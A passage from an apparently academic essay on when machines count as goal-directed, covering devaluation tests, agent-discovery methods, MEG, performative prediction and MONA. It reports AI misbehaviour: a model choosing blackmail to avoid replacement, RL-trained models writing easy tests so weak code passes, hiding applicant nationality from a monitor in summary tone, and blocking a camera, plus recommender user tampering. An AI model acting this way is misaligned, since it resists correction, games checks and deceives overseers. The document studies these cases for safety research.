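With machines, we can check directly whether the reward has lost its value. In the two-room example, a machine can stay in room 1 for a reward of 1 or go to room 2, which used to give 10. The animal experiments are fairly similar. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off* models the rat's task as two steps, pressing the lever and entering the food tray, which together earn a reward of 1 until poison changes it to −1.

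To copy Adams's design, we empty room 2 and put each machine directly into it several times, without letting it use the door. Then we return the machine to room 1, switch off its learning and record its first choice. R-Max, which plans with a learned model, now has a reward of 0 for room 2 in its table, so it stays. A planner that cannot learn will also stay if its programmer enters the change in its model. The Q-learner has lowered its value for the action in room 2, but only a trip through the door can update its value for "go", which is still 9, so it goes. The supervised copy, which was trained on the Q-learner's choices, also goes.

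If we leave the Q-learner's learning on and skip the preliminary visits, it has to find out by going. Suppose that it starts with values of 9 for "go", 10 for the action in room 2 and 1 for "stay", and keeps choosing the higher value in room 1:

| Trip to the empty room | Value of "go" afterwards | Value of the action in room 2 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 6.75 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.25 |
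| 4 | 2.81 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 1.69 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.16 |

The first trip doesn't lower the value of "go", because when the machine arrives, its estimate for the action in room 2 is still 10. After the sixth trip the machine stays, but the copy never does.

Contingency degradation would change where the door leads. R-Max stores this in a separate table from the rewards, so the two tests check different parts of its model. The Q-learner mixes both into a single value for "go", though this lets it choose faster. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* reports the same trade-off in psychology, where researchers regard habits as more efficient but less flexible than goal-directed control.

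The Q-learner's failure may show that it has no goal, or only that it has stored the results of pursuing one. Dung holds that habitual control still shows preferences between states of the world, though it isn't directly sensitive to how valuable those states are. That seems right for the Q-learner, since its 9 summarizes the rewards that followed earlier trips and it will revise the number if the rewards stop. Failing a devaluation test shows that the outcome's present value does not guide the choice, but not whether past outcomes shaped it. To find that out, we have to switch the learning back on and wait, and even this does not help with a frozen learner.

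Passing the test can also be misleading. Suppose engineers give a copy one more input, a light that is on when room 2 contains a reward, and train it on labels for when the light is on and when it is off. When the light goes out, the copy immediately stays where it is. It passes a devaluation test that the Q-learner fails, although it only looks up one more entry. A convincing test has to make a change for which the machine has no ready-made response.

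### Would it have had a different policy?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would choose another price if its customers were less sensitive to prices and it knew this. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not fit, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

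The definition is about policies, so the copy with the light does not meet it. The copy follows the rule "go if the light is on, stay if it is off" whatever happens in the world. If someone crosses the wires so that the light comes on when room 2 is empty, the copy will walk into the empty room.

Kenton and colleagues' example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand one otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the opposite side otherwise. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

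0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. A change to the ice or to the placement of the cheese can reverse this:

| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | right |

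To draw the graph, write three variables in a row and join them with arrows, where an arrow means direct causal influence:

choice → position → cheese obtained

Above each variable is a node for the mechanism that governs it, with an arrow pointing down to the variable. The mouse's policy is above its choice, the slipperiness of the ice is above the mouse's position, and the placement of the cheese is above whether the mouse gets any. Two more arrows run along the top row to the policy, one from the slipperiness and one from the placement. They mean that a mouse aware of a change in either one would adopt a different policy. These arrows run from right to left, opposite to those in the row below, because the policy depends on how later events respond to the choice, though every cause still comes before its effect.

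An experimenter can discover the graph in four steps:

1. Take two nodes, hold all the others fixed and change one of the pair. If the other changes, draw an arrow to it. Repeat this for every pair, in both directions.
2. For each arrow from a mechanism to a policy, cut the mechanism's variable off from its own effects and see whether the policy still responds. If the cheese no longer depends on the mouse's position, a change in the ice makes no difference to the mouse, so it cared about its position only as a means. It responds to the placement of the cheese without any further effect being involved.
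3. Cut the mouse's choice off from its effects. If its policy still responds to the placement of the cheese, something other than the consequences of its choice explains the response.
4. Call an arrow terminal if it survives step 2 and disappears in step 3. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility (what the agent values for its own sake) if one leaves its mechanism.

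Here the mouse's choice is the decision and getting the cheese is the utility. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right graph under certain assumptions. One is that agents respond optimally to every change, which is a lot to expect of a real mouse.

The mouse can learn about each change over many trials, and the experimenter records its policy after the policy has settled. So a rat that presses from habit can fail Adams's test and still count as an agent by this definition, if it would eventually stop pressing for food it dislikes. The same is true of a Q-learner that is still learning.

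The Q-learner no longer counts as an agent once its engineers freeze it. Kenton and colleagues accept this result for trained policies in general, and for thermostats. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat will still turn the cooler on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. The thermostat together with its design process is therefore an agent, and so is a frozen policy together with its training. Kenton and colleagues think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

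For the supervised copy, the answer depends on which part of that process we include. If we include the Q-learner that supplied the labels, an empty room 2 would have led to a different copy, but if we include only the copy's own training, it would not. On this view, the copy alone is too small a system to ask about when we want to know whether it has a goal. The view is useful to an engineer who wants to know what a training process will produce, but less useful to someone who already has the finished machine and wants to know what it will do next.

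Kenton and colleagues apply the method to systems that recommend content. An earlier proposal was to reward such a system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But developers commonly fit such models to past clicks. If people reacted to recommendations differently, the model would predict different clicks, and training would produce a different policy. The system would therefore still be adapting to its effect on people's opinions.

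The result also depends on how the experimenter describes the situation. If the graph leaves out the cheese, the procedure labels the mouse's position as what the mouse values. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) raises a related objection with a mouse that can see which side the cheese is on. The procedure finds an agent if the experimenter treats the cheese's location as a mechanism, but not if the experimenter treats it as an ordinary variable, even though the mouse does the same thing in both cases. The copy with the light has this problem too, since we could call the state of room 2 a mechanism and say that the copy adapts to it.

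### Agent or device?

Often nobody can rebuild the world to see what a system would do, and all we have is a record of its behaviour. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask which of two descriptions makes such a record more probable. A device follows a rule that maps inputs to outputs, while an agent tries to achieve a goal. If both descriptions are equally probable at the start, Bayes' rule gives

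P(agent | record) = P(record | agent) / [ P(record | agent) + P(record | device) ]

The test used a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The device rules could use only the type of square in front and the last move. That gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, error-free rules. Each agent headed for one of the balloons by the quickest route, with some chance of a mistake at each step. The device description was an average over many possible rules, and the agent description was an average over many possible goals.

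When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device description by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent description by about 900 to one. The agent description was also favoured when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, because a device would have had trouble getting there at all. In another run, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. The device description fitted this run better if agents could not change goals, but the agent description fitted much better once Orseau and colleagues allowed for occasional changes of goal.

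A purely reactive machine can count as an agent on this approach. Orseau and colleagues mention the policy network of AlphaGo, which plays the board game go. The network can play at a high level without searching ahead, and "it wants to win" describes it far more briefly than a list of its weights does. Orseau and colleagues agree with Dennett that a thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the temperature is below the set value" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the set value".

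But the method cannot distinguish a lucky system from a purposeful one. A maze robot whose table was filled at random and happens to be perfect gets the same score as one whose engineer worked out every move. Kenton and colleagues use their rock example to make this objection. They add that naming a goal cannot shorten the description of a system much if the system has only a few possible behaviours, as in the two rooms.

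The result also depends on which descriptions are compared. Orseau and colleagues picked the four goals by hand. Their devices could not see where on the grid they were, so the possible devices did not include a table of moves for each square. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the method gave a 92% probability that it was a device. Guessing each move with a probability of one in four would have fitted the record slightly better than either the device or the goal-directed description.

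### How much better than chance?

MacDermott and colleagues make this comparison with guessing part of their measure. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is the improvement over random guessing that we get by predicting a system's actions from a goal. For a single decision with n possible actions, write E[U | a, s] for the expected utility of action a in situation s. Someone who pursues the goal imperfectly takes action a with a probability proportional to

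exp( β × E[U | a, s] )

When β is 0, all actions are equally likely. As β grows, the best action becomes more and more likely. Of all the policies that achieve a given average utility, this one is the most random, which is why "maximum entropy" is in the name. The measure uses whichever β predicts the system best:

MEG = maximum over β of the average of [ log p(a | s) − log (1/n) ]

where p is the predicted probability of the action that the system actually took, and the logarithms are natural.

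Suppose that a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. The best β is log 2, which predicts a move towards the cheese with a probability of exactly 0.8. The average log probability is then

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

Random guessing between two directions gives log ½ = −0.69, so the score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and one that picks a side at random scores 0.

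MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on simulated policies in a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the machine towards it. Measured against the grid's own reward, the score was 2.4 for a policy that strayed from the best move 10% of the time and 0.2 for one that strayed 50% of the time. In a separate experiment on optimal policies, the score fell from 37.8 when the target was a single square to 18.9 when there were four target squares in each direction. Reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it, because more policies would reach it without trying.

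An experimenter who doesn't know the goal can search for the utility function that gives the highest score. The experimenter has to restrict the search, because any policy without randomness gets the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly its own outputs. MacDermott and colleagues therefore measure goals over other variables, such as the machine's position, and warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very informative. If the chosen variables leave out the one the system is aiming at, the score may be misleadingly low.

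They also prove that if all of an action's influence on a later outcome passes through some earlier state, the system appears at least as goal-directed towards the earlier state as towards the outcome. So MEG cannot show that the Q-learner goes through the door for the reward rather than just to be in room 2. To separate means from ends, we need an intervention like Kenton and colleagues' cut. Emptying the room is one, because it breaks the link between room 2 and the reward.

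Oddly, however, MEG gives all three systems the same score in that test, 0.69, both before and after the change. While room 2 gives a reward of 10, the frozen Q-learner, the copy and the planner always go. After someone empties the room and tells the planner, the planner stays. The other two still go every time, which is now the worse option, but they keep their score because a large negative β predicts this behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that their measure treats a system that always minimises a utility like one that always maximises it, and suggest making the score negative when a system does worse than chance. The frozen learner and the copy would then score −0.69 after the change.

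The change from 0.69 to −0.69 shows another limit, which is that the score describes behaviour only in the situations where it was measured and may be quite different elsewhere. MacDermott and colleagues suggest also measuring MEG after interventions on the environment, which would bring it closer to the devaluation test. They expect the calculation, which already requires running different policies in the environment, to become impractical for large problems.

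### Measuring language models

A large language model that fails at a task may not have been pursuing the goal, or may have been unable to reach it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to distinguish these cases by measuring how far a model uses its capabilities towards the goal it has been given. Suppose a model gets 90% of sums right and follows 80% of plans without error. If a larger task requires one sum and one plan, and the errors are independent, the model should succeed 72% of the time. If it succeeds only 50% of the time, poor arithmetic and poor plan-following cannot explain the gap. A weaker model that should succeed 30% of the time, and does, would count as more goal-directed despite failing more often.

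Across four main tasks, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* found that most models were not fully goal-directed. It interprets the shortfall as unwillingness to use a capability. But combining several skills in one long task may itself be a skill, and a model that lacks it would show the same shortfall. The result also dates from April 2025, and developers have since released much more capable models. A perfect score would not necessarily be desirable, because many ethical principles forbid some effective means.

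The person who sets the task in these tests also sets the goal, so a high score shows that a model works hard at what someone asks for, but not what else it might be aiming at. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems become more capable, since a system with a different objective may find it useful to behave well. It also describes the current evidence for deliberate scheming by AI systems as limited and often anecdotal. A model that recognised a devaluation test could also give whatever response served its purposes. These possibilities are a reason to examine a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues hope to use MEG for this, by searching for utility functions that depend on a network's hidden states, the internal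 activity between its input and its output.

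## When does a system that predicts or answers begin to steer?

A forecast can change the thing it is about. If a bank's software rates a customer as likely to default, the bank charges her more interest, which makes it harder for her to repay. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative and point out that forecasts of traffic, crime and share prices can have the same effect. Such software influences the world whether or not anyone wanted it to. It begins to steer when it makes the predictions it does partly because of their influence.

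### Taking the data as given

Write θ for the settings of a predictive model and ℓ(z; θ) for its error on a case z. Write D(θ) for the mix of cases that arises once people act on the model's predictions. Perdomo and colleagues define two ways in which a model can be the best one available. A stable model, θₛ, has the lowest average error on the data that it has itself brought about:

θₛ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θₛ)

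An optimal model, θₒ, has the lowest average error once its own influence counts:

θₒ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

In the first formula, which defines stability, we compare settings on the same data. In the second, which defines optimality, we evaluate each setting on the data it would produce. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) describes stability as making good predictions in hindsight, and optimality as counterfactual, because it involves data that some other model would have produced.

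Suppose a newspaper announces each week the probability, q, of a petrol shortage. Readers who expect a shortage fill their tanks, so the announcement makes a shortage happen with probability p = 0.2 + 0.5q. The average squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

If the newspaper treats p as fixed, its best forecast is q = p. The stable forecast therefore satisfies q = 0.2 + 0.5q, which gives q = 0.4 and an average error of 0.24. To find the optimal forecast, we substitute 0.2 + 0.5q for p before minimizing the error. The error simplifies to 0.2 + 0.1q, which is lowest when q = 0, so the optimal forecast is that there will certainly be no shortage. This forecast is wrong one week in five, but its average error is lower because it makes shortages rarer and therefore easier to predict.

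| Forecast | Chance of a shortage | Error from announcing the wrong probability | Error from chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (stable) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0 (optimal) | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The optimal forecast minimises error, whether or not petrol stations stay full. If the probability of a shortage were 0.3 + 0.5q, the error would be 0.3 − 0.1q. The optimal forecast would then be 1, and publishing it would lead to shortages in 80% of weeks. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes the need for accuracy from the desire to influence the environment towards a specific outcome. A newspaper that publishes the optimal forecast influences events only to make the forecast more accurate, whereas a doctor who predicts an illness in time to prevent it wants a specific outcome and is glad to be wrong.

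A newspaper that regularly updates its forecast from last month's records will not find the optimum. If it starts by announcing 0, shortages occur 20% of the time, so it announces 0.2. Shortages then occur 30% of the time, so it announces 0.3, then 0.35, and so on towards 0.4. Perdomo and colleagues prove that such retraining reaches a stable model if the model's influence is weak enough and the error function has a suitable shape. Otherwise it may never settle. For example, if drivers avoid roads forecast to be busy, so that p = 1 − q, a forecast of 0.3 leads to one of 0.7, which leads back to 0.3. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where methods for finding stable models end up with the largest possible error, once the model's influence is taken into account.

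The retrained newspaper doubles the number of shortages, but its record doesn't show this, because it forecasts 40% and shortages occur 40% of the time. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the data and still make predictions computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. Asking what would happen if the influence were different doesn't settle the matter either. If readers ignored the newspaper, retraining would lead to a forecast of 20% instead of 40%, so Kenton and colleagues' definition, taken literally, would make the newspaper an agent. But the retrained newspaper adapts to its own influence only as it would adapt to a strike at the refinery. The chance to reduce its error by using that influence never affects its forecast.

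Finding the optimal forecast requires comparing forecasters after their forecasts have had their effects. Suppose one town's newspaper always announces 0.4 and another's always announces 0. A publisher who keeps the forecaster with the lower error will keep the second, perhaps without knowing why it did better.

### Incentives that training can hide

Some training procedures make the publisher's comparison by accident. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that could do better by changing their own future inputs, although their designers did not want them to. The paper calls an incentive hidden if the learner does not act on it, and uses two small tests to find out which training procedures keep it hidden.

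In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers in every round. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error in the current round, but it lowers the total error if the other number's variance is normally greater than 0.25.

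The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to the current round's reward and subtracts a full point from the next round's. A learner that always defects gets −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. The designers set the discount factor to 0 so that only the present reward should count. A learner passes the test if it defects.

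Ordinary training passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly varies training settings such as the learning rate. These learners often failed, especially in large populations with short intervals, although the rewards and the measure of error had not changed. Each learner had its own copy of the environment, so those that had cooperated in the past were benefiting from it when the procedure compared them. Cooperation then spread because of its effects, much as a trait spreads by natural selection, even though every learner was supposed to be short-sighted.

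Setting the discount to 0 does not guarantee that a learner will ignore the future. Even without a population, Q-learning with this setting failed the second test in three of five runs, cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. The learner cannot see its previous move. Because it usually repeats that move, most of its experience of cooperating comes after cooperating, when the reward is 0, and most of its experience of defecting comes after defecting, when the reward is −0.5. Its estimates for the two moves can therefore stay close together, and it sometimes keeps cooperating. The machine in the two-room example could see which room it was in, so with a discount of 0 it could never learn to give up a point now for ten points later.

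As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues use context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to whichever learner comes next, so the comparison no longer favours the one that cooperated. With context swapping, the results of both tests were close to those of ordinary training, though up to 20% of moves were still cooperative with ten learners and an interval of one step.

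Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose training rewarded it only for predicting what readers would click. Putting an article at the top increased the reader's interest in its topic. Readers who disliked the top articles became less likely to come back. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but its readers' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. This extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate; below that, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training. Context swapping did not help here. Krueger and colleagues had programmed the simulated readers to change, so the experiment provides evidence about what selection does to a recommender, but little evidence about how easily real readers change.

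Later work on recommenders calls this behaviour user tampering. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of it from 2022 and 2023, including one on how to estimate and penalise the preference changes a recommender causes. The paper classes user tampering as a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers would not want, and reports that researchers have since demonstrated reward hacking in large language models.

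### Predicting text and writing it

A large language model begins as a predictor that cannot affect what it predicts. It gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) uses the example of a text that begins "Elephants don't play". An untrained model might favour "purple" as the next word. If the text continues with "chess", an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make "chess" more likely.

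When someone uses a language model to write, each token it produces is added to its input, so it counts as an interactive machine, although its weights don't change and it keeps no record besides the text. Butlin says this use obscures how language models learned. During next-word training, the model's output has no effect on its next input, because the next word comes from the training text whatever the model predicted. The model therefore cannot learn from this training to produce a word for what it makes possible later, even though that skill would be useful when it writes.

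Suppose that in the training texts an opening is followed by "the" 60% of the time and by "once" 40% of the time. After "the", ten words are equally likely to come next. After "once", the next word is always "upon". Next-word training pushes the model towards a probability of 0.6 for "the" and 0.4 for "once". Giving "once" a higher probability would make the model's predictions worse at that point without making the following word any easier to predict, because the text is already written. But if engineers rewarded a model for how well it predicted its *own* text, it would do best to write "once" every time, because "upon" would then be certain to follow. It would be making the future easier to predict, as the optimal newspaper does.

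Now suppose the title of a text makes it clear that "upon" is coming. A good predictor will then give "once" nearly all the probability. It has looked ahead, but only to predict a word that someone else chose. Butlin thinks that language models may learn to do something like beam search internally, choosing a word partly by considering which words could follow it. Some translation systems use beam search to compare several possible sentences before they output one. In his view, even this would not make language models agents if they did it only to predict the next word better. Evidence of planning inside a language model is therefore not enough to show that the model writes in order to influence what follows.

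Butlin also describes a chatbot that would steer a conversation. It would use a language model to predict how a user would respond to each possible message, judge which resulting conversation was best, and choose its message accordingly. Next-word training would enable it to predict the responses but not to judge the conversations. He argues that a system needs some way to evaluate sequences of outputs in order to write for the sake of what comes later.

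Training text is no longer independent of the models, since much of it now comes from other models and developers sometimes train a model on its own revised answers. Each round of training still takes the data as given, though, like the newspaper that updates its forecast from last month's records. Developers could introduce a different kind of influence if they repeatedly kept whichever version of a model had the best ratings after a month of use. This would be a slow form of population-based training, and the version they kept might be one that had made its users easier to please.

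### What reward changes

Next-word prediction is now only the first stage in training a leading model. According to Barandiaran and Almendros, whose revised text covers models up to 2025, developers next train the model on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning to make it more likely to produce answers that people rate highly. To improve reasoning, they may have a second model score each step of an argument, or compare several complete attempts at the same problem and reward the better ones. Barandiaran and Almendros credit comparing attempts with the success of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Many companies do not publish such details, and Barandiaran and Almendros say that OpenAI has released very little about its models since GPT-3. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in January 2025 that developers were increasingly using reinforcement learning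 over several steps.

Rewarding a model for single answers can train it to take steps that lead to a right answer. Suppose a model gets 80% of problems right when it writes out its working first, but only 20% when it answers at once. If one in ten of its training texts shows the working, a model that only imitates them will write it out a tenth of the time, however useful it is. With reinforcement learning, developers can instead compare ten attempts at one problem. Suppose five show their working and four of those are right, while only one of the other five is. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the average is 0.5, so each right answer counts as +0.5 and each wrong one as −0.5. The attempts with working total 4 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the others total −1.5. Training therefore makes the model more likely to write out its working, which gets no reward of its own, because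 doing so tends to lead to a right answer.

Whether this is a bandit problem, in which outputs earn rewards without affecting later situations, depends on what we count as one output. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the system receives a reward, or a response from the environment that it could take into account. By that definition the whole answer is one step, and since the next problem does not depend on the answer, this is a contextual bandit problem. If we instead count each token as an output, the first line of working changes the input from which the model writes the last line, as in the example of the two rooms. The choice depends on whether we treat the model's own text as part of the system, just as we could ask whether a thermostat includes its heater.

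The second description seems better for deciding whether the outputs are instrumental. A person who does a sum on paper writes down the intermediate figures to get the answer, even if she throws the paper away afterwards. But this kind of training does not train the model to plan beyond the end of its answer. The model can learn to flatter a user because a flattering answer may get a higher rating immediately, but it does not learn from ratings to flatter him so that he will be easier to satisfy later.

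If the reward covers a whole conversation, it also depends on the user's replies. Training can then make the model more likely to ask a question that solves nothing by itself, such as "Which country are you in?", because the reply may lead to a much better answer two messages later. In the same way, a model could learn to talk users out of wanting things it does badly. Krueger and colleagues warned more generally in 2020 that a system trained on human feedback could improve its score by changing people's preferences.

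In long tasks with tools, the model writes commands that run programs, search the web or alter files, then reads the results. If reward comes only when the task is finished, training can reinforce an early command for what it made possible an hour later. This is the kind of reinforcement learning Butlin had in mind, with a computer system in place of the Atari screen.

| Training | What the output can change before the reward | What the model could learn to do for its later effects |
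|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | nothing | nothing |
| Reward for a single answer | the model's own text | write out useful working |
| Reward for a whole conversation | also what the user says next | ask a question, or change what the user wants |
| Reward at the end of a long task | also files, programs and websites | prepare for later steps, or tamper with the final check |

Some reasoning models learned their habits by imitation rather than from reward. According to Barandiaran and Almendros, DeepSeek used a large model to generate about 800,000 reasoned answers and then trained smaller models to imitate them. The smaller models are a commercial version of the supervised copy of the Q-learner. On Butlin's account, the large model's reasoning may be instrumental but the smaller models' reasoning is not, even if both produce the same text.

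### Agents, libraries or characters

Barandiaran and Almendros deny that any of this makes a language model an agent. They argue that an agent must meet three conditions: it must produce or at least sustain itself as something distinct from its surroundings; its norms must come from what it needs to keep going; and it must be the source of its interaction with its environment and regulate that interaction by those norms. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three, because it builds itself out of what it absorbs and would fall apart without that material. A patient does not act when a nurse moves her, even if the movement is good for her, because she is not its source.

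They argue that a language model fails each condition. People and machines maintain it from outside, and its developers choose the error that its training reduces. It is also "fundamentally reactive", because it has no internal state and needs a prompt to start. They compare it to the man in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. But they accept that feeding its text back to it, especially with added memory and tools, lets the model direct more of the interaction.

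The claim that the model is reactive is roughly correct, apart from the random choice among likely tokens, but it proves as little here as it did for the maze robots. A model's transcript is also a much richer record than a robot's position in a maze. Barandiaran and Almendros also say that a language model never notices its own mistakes unless prompted, but elsewhere acknowledge that developers now often build planning and self-checking into reasoning models. Their case therefore depends mainly on the requirement of self-maintenance. Someone who accepts that requirement can deny that language models have goals however developers train them, so only someone who rejects it needs to look at the training.

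In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict the next word, in reply to critics who say that prediction is all a language model does. For example, a model that has to continue a physics textbook would do better with some grasp of physics. They also compare training to natural selection, since both keep what works, and say that such a process creates a clear sense of a goal. The comparison does not establish this, because training also selected the weights of the image classifier AlexNet, which gave AlexNet a function but not necessarily a goal.

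Goldstein and Levinstein think there is a strong case that language models represent the world, but they find the evidence inconclusive on whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires would require. In *Does AI Have a Mind?* (HKU Bulletin, 2025), Goldstein said that models had started to show more agency over the previous year, for instance by taking over a user's screen to complete tasks, but he was still unsure whether they had beliefs and desires.

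The answer may depend on how similar to ours a mind must be. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers language agents, programs built around a language model that keep some of their records in ordinary language. One theory identifies a desire by the role common sense gives it, such as leading to actions that would satisfy it. A goal written in an agent's records could play that role. A stricter theory also requires internal workings that resemble those psychology finds in people, and under that theory language agents may have no desires.

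A third reading is that a language model plays characters. Its training texts include the words of many kinds of people, and it can continue their sentences without sharing any of their aims. On role-play accounts, the goals that appear in a conversation belong to the character the prompt calls up, as a murderer's motives in a novel belong to the murderer rather than the novelist. Barandiaran and Almendros make a similar point when they describe a chatbot as a talking library whose users supply the sense that somebody is there.

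In 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude a fictional scenario in which it could either accept being replaced or blackmail an engineer to prevent it. HKU Bulletin reports that Claude chose blackmail. The model may have had a goal of surviving, or it may have recognised a familiar kind of story and continued it. If it was continuing a story, whether it chose blackmail would depend on how much the scenario resembled fiction. An experimenter could test this by making the scenario more or less like fiction while keeping the danger to the model the same.

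Role-play explains how goal-directed behaviour could appear without the model learning from the effects of its outputs. A model imitating a determined person will try a second route when the first fails, as that person would. The comparison with a novelist is less reassuring when the model has tools, because a model playing a blackmailer can send a real email, and the harm to the engineer who receives it doesn't depend on whether the motive was the model's or the character's. If developers use reinforcement learning to reward completed tasks, characters that complete tasks become more common. The model then plays them because of what they achieve, which makes it harder to attribute the goals to the characters alone.

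### Foresight without reward from later steps

If learning from later effects is what makes outputs instrumental, removing those effects from training should make a difference. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. Instead of counting later rewards, the system learns to choose the action, a, in situation s that maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

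where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be for what comes next. The overseer must not base this opinion on what actually happened afterwards.

In the two-room example, a MONA learner would have a discount of 0. If the overseer thinks that access to room 2 is worth 9, the value of "go" approaches 0 + 9, so the machine goes. It behaves like the ordinary learner, but it relies on the overseer's foresight instead of its own. If someone empties room 2, the ordinary learner will eventually learn to stay, while the MONA learner will keep going until the overseer changes her mind.

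Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. It earned a reward for correct tests, and then for a program that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, so that poor programs would pass. With MONA, it earned less reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests. Both methods used the same feedback, but only ordinary reinforcement learning gave the test-writing step credit for the reward the program earned later.

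In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues made up the data so that the right decision matched the applicant's nationality every time, but matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning made better decisions than should have been possible without knowing the nationality, yet the monitor that checked its summaries found almost nothing. When they changed only the nationality in the applications, this model's performance fell sharply. It had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, for instance by describing the same income and expenses more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model did about as well as it could without the nationality,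 and changing the nationality made no difference to its score.

The monitor may not have taught the first model to conceal what it was doing. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's signal, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid the information. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

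The third setting was a simple grid in which a machine had to push one box into a hole. A camera watched the hole and ended the episode when a box went in. A machine that first blocked the camera with one box could score twice. The MONA machine did not learn this trick, but machines that took more future steps into account did.

The source of the approval matters as much as the short horizon. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's opinion of a loan summary with the result a fixed copy of the model got from it, the model again learned to covertly include the applicant's nationality. Approval based on results brings back the later effects that MONA is supposed to exclude. Farquhar and colleagues regard the proposal to reward recommenders for predicted clicks as a special case of MONA, but it has the same weakness when the predictions come from past clicks.

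MONA does not prevent a system from misbehaving within a single step, for example by flattering the user or misleading the overseer about the action she is judging. It may also reduce performance, because the system will not learn good plans that the overseer cannot recognise. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a system trained with MONA could have found AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to expert players. In early 2025 they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time. They add that if developers have given a model a "character", it may pursue long-term schemes that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. Krueger and colleagues' experiments suggest that developers could also reintroduce selection for later effects. If they train twenty MONA systems and keep the one that completes the most tasks, they are selecting for those effects,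 even though every system learned with a horizon of one step.

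## Can a reactive machine have content of its own?

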